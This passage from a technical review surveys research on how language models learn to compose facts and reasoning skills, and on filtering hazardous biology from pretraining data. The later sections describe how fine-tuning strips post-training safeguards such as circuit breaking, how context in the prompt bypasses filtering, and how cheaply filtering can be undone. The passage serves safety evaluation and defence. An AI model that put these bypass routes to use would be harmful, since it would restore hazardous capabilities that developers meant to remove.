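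With 7.2 two-hop examples per atomic fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it had answered at most 9% of new questions correctly, even when their facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of these questions correctly. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, also occurs in networks trained on modular arithmetic. On questions that combined the facts set aside from two-hop training, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, although the model had memorised all of them.

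The model generalised sooner when it was trained on more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the number of examples per fact fixed did not make it generalise sooner.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising every answer means storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Looking up two facts in turn means storing at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training eventually favours the solution that stores less, especially with strong weight decay. A higher ratio increases the storage needed for memorising but barely affects the storage needed for looking facts up, while a larger world increases both in the same proportion. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, a longer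 table of answers did change the outcome, probably because the rule takes up about the same space however long the table is.

### Why the second fact needs its own copy

To find out how the model combined facts, the researchers replaced its internal states one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In terms of the example, the lower five layers use "Barack" and "wife" to find Michelle. The upper layers then use Michelle and "born in" to find 1964.

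Within a single prediction, information moves only from lower layers to upper ones. When a model answers a two-hop question by first identifying Michelle and then recalling her birth year, it cannot go back to the lower layers where it first stored the year, so the upper layers need their own copy. Training only on "Michelle was born in 1964" does not create that copy, because the lower layers can already give the answer. Training on two-hop examples does, but only for the facts those examples use in the second step.

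A similar model did not have this problem when the task was to compare two entities, such as saying which of two people is older. It succeeded even on facts it had never seen in a comparison. It could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed that the second fact is the obstacle. They used a world with the same size and ratio, and also tested questions in which only one of the two facts had appeared in two-hop training examples. They then trained a *looped* transformer, whose upper four layers reuse the parameters of its lower four, so that both steps can draw on the same stored facts.

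| Facts that had appeared in two-hop training examples | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer | Looped transformer, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the first | Almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | Almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

The last column comes from questions in ordinary English, built from a public database of facts. Looping helped there too, though less.

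In the ordinary transformer, blocking attention in the top three layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero but hardly affected accuracy on single facts. When the model recalls a single fact, the earlier layers have already found the answer, and the top three only turn it into the right output. Training on single facts therefore does not train those layers to look anything up.

### Closing the gap with different data

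In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) changed only the training data, an option for developers who may not want to change a model's architecture. The relation "born in" comes third in the two-hop question "Barack, wife, born in" but second in the atomic fact "Michelle, born in". The researchers added no two-hop examples, but they did add another copy of every atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder at the front, which moved "born in" to third place in the copy.

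In a world with 200 entities, 20 relations and 12.6 two-hop examples per fact, this raised accuracy on never-combined facts from near zero to 100%. Further experiments showed which parts of the data mattered:

- When only the set-aside facts had placeholder copies, the model still could not combine them.
- When all the familiar facts but only some of the set-aside ones had placeholder copies, accuracy improved only partly.
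- When the training data contained no two-hop examples at all, the model could not combine even the familiar facts.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that familiar facts connect the placeholder format to two-hop questions, and that this connection extends to the set-aside facts because they share the format. This is a hypothesis, since a placeholder does not obviously force the upper layers to store anything. The method also worked less well in the original world of 2,000 entities, where accuracy rose later and had not reached 100% when training ended.

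Real pretraining also differs from the experiments of Wang, Yue and colleagues because it trains models to predict every token, whereas their models learned to predict only the final answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two kinds of training in a world with two separate groups of 500 entities. The models learned atomic facts about both groups but saw two-hop examples about only one. On two-hop questions about the other group, an ordinary transformer and two looped ones never got more than 1.2% right with either kind of training. The simplest looped design probably failed because the training data had only 2 two-hop examples per fact, compared with 7.2 in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

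Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a word embedding, the form "Michelle" would take if it were written in the input. Their most reliable design had a final accuracy of 96% to 100% on the never-combined facts when trained only on final answers. When trained on every token, it peaked at 78% on average, and its final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%. Accuracy fell because the second look-up got worse, even though the model could still recall both facts separately.

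Training a model to predict every token can interfere with finding the bridge entity. After "Barack's wife's", the text might continue with "birthplace" or "job", so the model learns to predict a likely relation where it could be working out who the wife is. One of the new designs learned to combine the untrained facts only after the researchers removed this prediction from its training. Its accuracy then reached 81% to 98%, but later collapsed. Experiments that train only on final answers may therefore make silent composition look easier to learn than it is in pretraining.

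Sometimes the data do not determine what the combination should be. Suppose a corpus mentions grandparents only in families whose parents it never names. Nothing in the corpus shows that a grandparent is a parent's parent, but a single family with all three generations would show this. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) tested this idea with small linear networks, which represent each entity as a point and each relation as a fixed movement between points. Adding one linking fact raised accuracy on withheld combinations from about 3% to 100% in networks with two or three layers, and from 11% to 77% in single-layer networks. The result shows what the data determine, but it is weak evidence about whether a transformer would use that information, because these networks can combine relations simply by adding movements.

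### Why easy and hard examples work together

Longer chains are even harder. Suppose a prompt says that John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, then asks what day John plays. The model has to supply the missing link, that a quarterback plays football, from its stored knowledge. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analysed chains in which k links from the prompt alternate with k stored ones. Each link matches N items one to one, and the model has to give the final answer without writing out the intermediate steps.

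About kN log N examples contain enough information to work out the stored links. But if every example has the full length, a broad class of learners resembling gradient descent provably needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows like N^(ck), for some constant c. Getting some of the links right does not make the final answer more predictable, so the learner gets no sign of progress.

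The problem disappears when the training data also contain chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k links of each kind. About k⁴N⁶ examples are then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies k⁴N⁶ by 16 but squares N^(ck).

The first layer learns single links from the shortest chains. The second joins two links into a chain, the third joins two of those chains into a chain of four, and five layers are enough for a chain of sixteen. A layer receives no useful training signal until the layer below it works, so the layers learn in this order even when short and long chains are mixed throughout training. A developer therefore needs to include easy examples but does not have to present them first.

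The proof covers a simplified transformer with some of its parameters fixed by hand, but the results of a small experiment with a standard transformer were consistent with it. The standard transformer learned chains of four from 100,000 examples of lengths one, two and four, but failed when trained only on chains of four. Easy examples help in a similar way to the common skills in power-law training, since both give the model something it can learn before it can solve whole problems.

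Models may learn the parts of a task in a different order from people. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. People start with the last digit, because carrying runs from right to left. The models learned the leading digit of the sum first, even when they had to write the digits in reverse order. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the models failed to learn any of the lower digits. A curriculum based on how people add could therefore leave out the examples a model learns from first.

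### Dividing a budget between facts and written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't need a second copy of each fact. Once it has written "Michelle", her name is part of the text, and the model can look up her birth year as it would for any other question. But it still has to learn to work through a chain of facts, and the reasoning traces in its training data may use only some of the facts it knows. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed amount of training between atomic facts and reasoning traces in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*.

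The researchers invented a world with 64 entities and 8 relations, which makes 512 facts. An atomic example covers one step, such as where relation 3 leads from entity 17. A trace follows a chain of L relations and lists the entity reached at each step. Every fact appeared in the atomic examples, but the researchers kept a fraction q of the facts out of the traces. They tested a one-layer transformer on chains that used at least one of these held-out facts.

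Training on a mixture of atomic examples and traces gave higher accuracy than training on either alone. The traces don't contain the held-out facts, and the atomic examples don't cover the later steps of a chain.

The researchers derived the best mixture for a simpler, linear model. Let b be the share of training weight given to atomic examples. Early in training, the improvement on held-out facts in later steps is proportional to

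b × (1 − b) × [b + (1 − b) / (L(1 − q))].

The formula includes the factor b because only atomic examples teach the held-out facts, and the factor 1 − b because only traces teach the later steps. The improvement is therefore zero when b is 0 or 1. The term in square brackets measures how well the model knows the facts used in the traces, which it needs in order to learn from them. Traces teach these facts less well when they are longer, because their training weight is spread over more steps, and when they cover more facts, because each fact gets less practice. Atomic examples are more valuable in both cases.

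| Steps in the chain (L) | Facts kept out of traces (q) | Best share of atomic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 61% |
| 8 | 25% | 64% |

Longer reasoning calls for more practice with single facts, but the effect is modest. In this model, the best share of such practice is always between one third and two thirds.

The one-layer transformer generally followed both trends. However, for chains of three and four steps with 30% of the facts held out, the best share did not fit the predicted effect of holding out more facts. In those cases several mixtures gave nearly the same accuracy, and Huang and colleagues trained only three models per setting, so which mixture came out best may be due to chance. The theorem also assumes equal numbers of relations and entities, and it uses a different measure of error from the experiments. The experiments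 therefore support the direction of the trends more than the percentages in the table.

### Tests with language and mathematics

The same researchers repeated the test in English, with 32 invented people and 32 relations such as "assessor" and "trainer". A 12-million-parameter transformer learned from single statements and from worked answers that named each person along the chain. Training on a mixture of the two again worked better than training on either alone for chains with held-out facts. The best mixtures for four-step questions contained more single statements than the best mixtures for two- and three-step questions. Holding out more facts lowered the best accuracy and generally either narrowed the range of good mixtures or moved it towards fewer single statements.

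The mathematics experiment was closer to ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters on a 10-billion-token mix of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. They measured the models' loss on written solutions to school word problems.

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on school problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
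| 100% | 7.513 |

This is weaker evidence about atomic facts, because web pages on mathematics also contain explanations and worked examples. The collection of worked solutions also held only 277 million tokens, so the model went through it about seven times at a share of 20% and 36 times at 100%. Much of the damage at the high end probably came from overfitting to this repeated data. Huang and colleagues report that, as their theory predicts, the best share also changed with the number and difficulty of the available solutions, but for this they compared only shares of 10%, 20% and 30%.

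Worked solutions helped most when they were present from the beginning. In runs of 10,000 steps with the same total amount of worked solutions, the loss was 1.744 when the model saw them throughout, 1.771 when they started after 4,000 steps and 2.411 when they started after 8,000. In the last case the model saw only worked solutions for its final 2,000 steps, so the switch to a single kind of data may have done more harm than the delay. Later work in the series by Allen-Zhu and Li also recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. However, all of its large models were trained on the same kind of web text, so it did not test whether such examples would teach them to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

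## Can later training take a model beyond its pretraining data?

In the experiments so far, models have mostly learned from text that people or programs wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle learn something that no document contains. Some studies find that this only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, while others find that it produces new abilities. Both findings can be right, because the outcome depends on how hard the problems are for that model and on what it learned earlier.

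### The case that reasoning stays inside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that a model's written reasoning imitates patterns from its training data and fails when a problem differs from them. They tested this using two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The models had to write out each step. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

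A model got the whole solution right every time on pairs of operations that had appeared in training. When it had trained on three of the four possible pairs, it got 0.01% of solutions right on the fourth. It wrote the correct intermediate step but then gave the wrong answer, apparently because it continued as it would for the most similar pair it had trained on. Models trained on the two different operations in only one order wrote the wrong intermediate step when tested on the other order, but still got the right answer, since both orders turn ABCD into OPQN.

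Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings could not handle three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer steps. Inserting a stray token into the problem lowered accuracy more than deleting or replacing one.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it is

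test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ,

where B is the largest possible loss on one problem and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is twice the largest loss a model can have. The theorem therefore allows models to fail on new problems but does not predict that they will.

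The experiments are better evidence, but their setting is very narrow. Training on only four pairs of operations and one string length does little to make a model learn that operations can be separated and recombined. The regression models in earlier experiments likewise memorised their tasks when there were few and learned a general method when there were many. The failures were also easy to repair, since the models quickly learned the missing pairs when these made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models had already learned from broad text, but their fine-tuning used the same narrow problems.

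### When more reliable steps look like a new ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, using benchmarks that include mathematics and programming. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up or overtook them. The paper concludes that the original models could already produce all the trained models' reasoning paths.

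This comparison uses pass@k, which can make the same improvement look like two different things. Suppose that a model gets each operation in a problem right 70% of the time, that errors are independent, and that training raises this to 95%:

| Accuracy per operation | 10 operations, one attempt | 10 operations, pass@128 | 17 operations, one attempt | 17 operations, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
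| 70% | 2.8% | 97% | 0.2% | 26% |
| 95% | 60% | Almost 100% | 42% | Almost 100% |

The model has learned only to make fewer mistakes per step. On the shorter problems, this hardly changes pass@128, so the training seems just to have made the model more reliable. On the longer ones, it raises pass@128 from 26% to almost 100%, which looks like a new ability. But a rise in pass@128 shows only that a model can now reach answers it would rarely have reached in 128 attempts before, not that those answers were impossible for it.

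### Problems at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether difficulty explains the conflicting results. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, set in a zoo, a school system or a film festival. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right. The models solved almost all problems in this range, as measured by pass@128, sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost never solved longer ones.

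The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty:

| Operations per training problem | Relation to pretraining | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Already covered | Barely rose |
| 9 to 12 | Partly covered | Rose |
| 11 to 14 | Just beyond | Rose |
| 17 to 20 | Far beyond | Barely rose |

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, all four versions improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's *edge of competence*.

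The training method helps explain why the edge matters. It samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. With six attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 0.6% when the model solves the problem 0.1% of the time, 47% when it solves it 10% of the time, and 6% when it solves it 99% of the time. The model therefore learned almost nothing directly from problems with 17 to 20 operations. It could still improve on them by practising shorter problems that use the same operations.

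This explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining data, so pass@128 on standard benchmarks has little room to rise. Studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining had hardly covered. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. When pretraining included more problems from the upper end of its difficulty range, models did better after reinforcement learning, but they gained less from it because they were already better before it.

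Difficulty must also be judged separately for each model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) places useful problems between those a given model always fails and those it always solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples many answers to find the boundary of what the model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond that boundary, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the teacher also supplied information, so the result does not show that rewards alone can extend a model's abilities.

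### Why 0.1% of a new context failed and 1% worked

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can apply skills learned in a common context to a rare one. In pretraining, problems in the common context had 2 to 20 operations, while those in the rare context had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, at all lengths. When the rare context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models never learned to solve its longer problems. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

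A likely reason is that the problems leave some relations unstated. A question about schools may ask for the total number in a city without saying that this is the sum of its elementary schools, high schools and medical schools. A model that has seen too few such questions fails to add the right quantities, so its attempts earn no reward. The reward stayed flat throughout these runs.

The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In another experiment, the rare context again made up 0.1% of pretraining, but its problems ranged from 2 to 20 operations. The models could solve problems in that context even when reinforcement learning included none of them. When pretraining included only two-operation examples of the rare context, the context had to appear in both stages. With the context at 1% of pretraining, including it in up to 1% of the reinforcement-learning problems made little difference,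 but including it in 10% of them raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

On problems with up to ten operations, the models' correct solutions in the rare context mostly followed structures from the common one. On longer problems, more of the structures were new, so the models did not simply reuse solutions with the nouns changed.

### What mid-training adds

Mid-training on worked solutions can teach a model about problems it cannot yet solve, because the model learns from every token of a correct solution without having to produce one itself. Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal compute. By their estimate, one reinforcement-learning problem with six attempts of 2,048 tokens uses as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Both stages concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

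For pass@1 on the shorter problems, the best split was 80% mid-training and 20% reinforcement learning. For the longer problems, it was 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longer problems. However, when the budget was equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on them. Mid-training therefore prepares a model for reinforcement learning with less compute, but it isn't always necessary.

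### Chess: good moves surface, and so do bad ones

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pretraining and later training together in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and rewarded them for solving puzzles completely.

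Performance after reinforcement learning depended heavily on pretraining. A model's pretraining loss strongly predicted its later pass@1, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value, and models pretrained on more chess games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning still grew as total compute increased, rising from 5% to 32% for pass@1 in a 20-million-parameter chess model.

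But pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger chess models and sometimes fell. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. So training on hard problems does not guarantee a higher pass@k. The chess results may differ from the word-problem results because a longer word problem needs more of the same operations, while a harder puzzle may need a different idea. A move below 5% may also have been within reach before training, since a move with a probability of 4% has about an even chance of turning up in 16 attempts.

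### Why a model also needs easy problems

Rewarding only final answers works badly when every problem is long. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which a model sees the links of two chains, starts somewhere on one of them and has to name that chain's last item. A model that guesses between the two ends is right half the time.

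Suppose a model has a 70% chance at each step of moving to the next item and a 30% chance of jumping to a random place. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. Two steps from the end, it is right 74.5% of the time, and cutting the chance of a jump to 25% raises this to 78.1%. Twenty steps from the end, the same improvement raises its accuracy only from 50.04% to 50.16%. At that distance, the reward contains almost no information about whether the model's steps have improved.

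The researchers proved that, for a simplified one-layer transformer, training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length when enough examples start near the end, and exponentially without such examples. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. The model solved 52.9% of new problems at difficulty level 15 after training only on that level, 91.6% after training on a mix of levels 1 to 10, and 96.2% after training on a mix of levels 1 to 15. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

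This need not conflict with the advice to avoid problems that a model has already mastered. Zhang and colleagues' models had learned the easy problems in pretraining, while the Qwen model had no specific training on the equations. A broad mix is also likely to include some problems at the edge of the model's competence, even as that edge moves during training.

### Component skills before combinations

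Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested what a model has to know before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and a set of fictional biographies. The two skills were answering questions from facts stored in the model's parameters and answering them from facts in the prompt, and the combined task required both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model had to recall who the editor's business partner was and what that person did.

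Fine-tuning on about 181,000 combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar sequences of relations but only 18% on sequences that included an untrained relation. Fine-tuning on the two skills separately gave 35% and 24%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills. It helped much less when the model had learned only one skill. It did little for models fine-tuned on a small sample of combined questions, although these had started with similar accuracy.

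Reinforcement learning still gave the model with both skills an advantage at 512 attempts per question, whereas the advantage for the model fine-tuned on the combined task had disappeared by 32. Before reinforcement learning, the model with both skills usually went wrong early, when reading a fact from the prompt, but afterwards it usually went wrong late, when recalling a stored fact. It had apparently learned to move between the two sources. It already had some practice at chaining, because the separate questions required two to five steps within one source.

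Rewarding a model only for individual skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to update lists, search trees and other data structures. Rewarding single insertions and deletions improved performance on those operations but rarely on sequences of them, while rewarding sequences improved both. In a sequence, an early mistake affects every later step, and the model has to continue from states that never occur in single-step practice. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests teaching the components first and then rewarding their combination.

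### When should reasoning data arrive?

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tests timing at a larger scale, with 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens. Some received reasoning data (questions with worked answers) during pretraining, and others only during fine-tuning. Including it in pretraining gave an average gain of 19%, and more fine-tuning data did not fully close the gap for models pretrained without it. This agrees with the smaller experiments in which worked solutions helped most when they were present from the start.

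A wide range of reasoning patterns mattered most in pretraining, with an average gain of 11%, while data quality mattered more in fine-tuning, with a gain of 15%. Some high-quality pretraining data seemed to make no difference until after fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have undervalued it. Adding more fine-tuning data indiscriminately could undo the benefit of early reasoning data.

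*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) gives a possible explanation, based on a mathematical model and experiments with GPT-2 on synthetic data. Balanced pretraining builds abilities that later training can activate. Fine-tuning works best with a few challenging examples, because too many weaken the abilities built in pretraining. Reinforcement learning keeps producing better results with more data, as long as the tasks are not too hard.

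What counts as quality is less clear. In the study of repeated reasoning traces, models learned about as much from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones. How a solution is laid out may sometimes matter more than whether its answer is correct.

### Do the 2026 proofs go beyond recombination?

These studies all test whether models can extend skills they already have. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, instead tested whether a model could work out a missing concept, the number zero. They trained models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every problem that contained zero except as the last digit of an answer such as 10. Models with 800,000 and 124 million parameters failed on problems with zero, as did two open models with about a billion.

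This changed when the training data included a few problems involving zero. With 64 of them among 10,000 training problems, a 124-million-parameter model that had first trained on ordinary text got more than 60% of such problems right. A model that had not first trained on text needed about twice as many of these examples to do as well. The original test was harsh, since the models had never seen zero added or subtracted and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

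Much larger systems have solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Zeng and colleagues mention an early case, a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős that AI start-ups had helped to solve by the end of 2025. Larger results followed in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI released the manuscripts on October 6 and withdrew three over a sign error. The release contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes two AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, one released by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. They show that no method using polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, although such methods exist for the similar-looking determinant. The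 question had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

These answers were not in any training corpus, so the models cannot have recalled them. The models were also not always repeating the majority view. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes another proof that OpenAI released that month. The proof establishes that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2. The failures of small models with narrow training therefore do not set a limit for large systems.

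It is harder to say whether the proofs are new combinations of familiar skills or something more. Every proof, human or not, combines permitted steps, so the question only makes sense for larger parts such as techniques and definitions. A proof would be a new combination if it used a known technique on a problem where nobody had tried it. It would be something more if it introduced a concept that the literature lacked and that the proof could not easily do without.

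The experiments on reinforcement learning make it plausible that models produce new proofs by combining known techniques. Published mathematics covers a huge range of techniques, its problems run from school exercises to open questions, and software can check formal proofs. Small gains in accuracy per step can also make much longer arguments possible. As Zeng and colleagues note, models that prove theorems now generate and check some of their own training data. A proof can therefore be very different from anything a human wrote but fairly similar to problems the system has practised. This evidence does not rule out that models also form new concepts.

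Mathematicians could start by tracing the main ideas of each proof to earlier work. A match would support recombination, but a failed search would be inconclusive without access to the training data, which most developers of frontier models do not publish. Developers could also test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, allowing it many attempts and using a proof checker. If it occasionally found the same proofs, then the later training mainly made it more reliable. The most direct test would be a larger version of the experiment with zero. Developers would remove a technique and everything that depends on it from the corpus, train a model on the rest, and see whether it reinvents the technique. This would take a full training run, and differently worded traces of the technique could easily remain in the corpus.

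## How many documents does it take to add or remove an ability?

Developers can measure how much of a corpus is text of a certain kind by counting the documents of that kind or by calculating their share of the tokens. If a corpus grows tenfold through the addition of other text, the share of medical papers falls to a tenth, but their number stays the same. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested which measure matters, both by deleting one kind of document before pretraining and by adding a few documents of a new kind.

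### Deleting documents on dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their simpler filter deleted the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of these terms. A more selective version passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it labelled harmless. On a test set that included web pages, the simpler filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

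The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

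| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Keywords in pretraining and mid-training | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Keywords in pretraining, keywords and classifier in mid-training | 34% | 27% | 58% |

On the first test, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, either because they had still learned some of the material or because the answer options still contained clues. On the second, they did about as well as guessing. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. But all of these models were weak for their size, so the results do not show how much a stronger model could infer from the remaining text.

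### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects. The training went through the papers twice, over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with such safeguards.

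The likely reason is that safeguards added after pretraining mostly change how a model uses knowledge that remains in its parameters. Fine-tuning then only has to reverse that change, whereas it has to teach the facts to a model that never stored them.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach little about biological weapons. The filtered models did not improve on the hazard questions, but models that had undergone *circuit breaking*, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, quickly became able to answer them again. The circuit-broken models must therefore still have stored much of the knowledge.

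Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small subset of documents. Adding false documents about the hazardous subjects during mid-training did not help remove the knowledge, and on several tests it raised the models' scores.

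### Replications and objections

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering their training data. Filtering worked better in larger models. After the researchers deleted medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead deleted individual medical words and phrases, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

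Deleting whole documents works less well because text on other subjects also contains medical passages. A model can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

They found a smaller gain in durability than *Deep Ignorance* did. They measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after pretraining, while the model trained without individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much.

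*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports even faster recovery. Its document-filtered model with a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Much of this difference probably comes from how each study measured recovery. A model can learn the vocabulary and layout of medical papers from a few examples, which helps it predict their text, but it needs particular facts to answer questions. Claims about how long filtering lasts therefore need to specify the test.

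Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to lower the probability the model assigned to some of the deleted documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Its loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions.

The strongest objection is that an ability removed by filtering can be cheap to restore. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored it for about $80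 of computing time or less.

The same study estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be harder. The collection that supplied the 24,453 papers cost over $200,000 to produce, though that figure also covers its test questions and material on other subjects.

The protein models also show that filtering cannot remove what a model learns from other data. In one test, models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Scaling from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. The filtered models apparently learned some of the same regularities from other proteins. By the same reasoning, removing documents should work better for isolated facts than for skills that models can learn from many kinds of text.

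### Adding 250 documents

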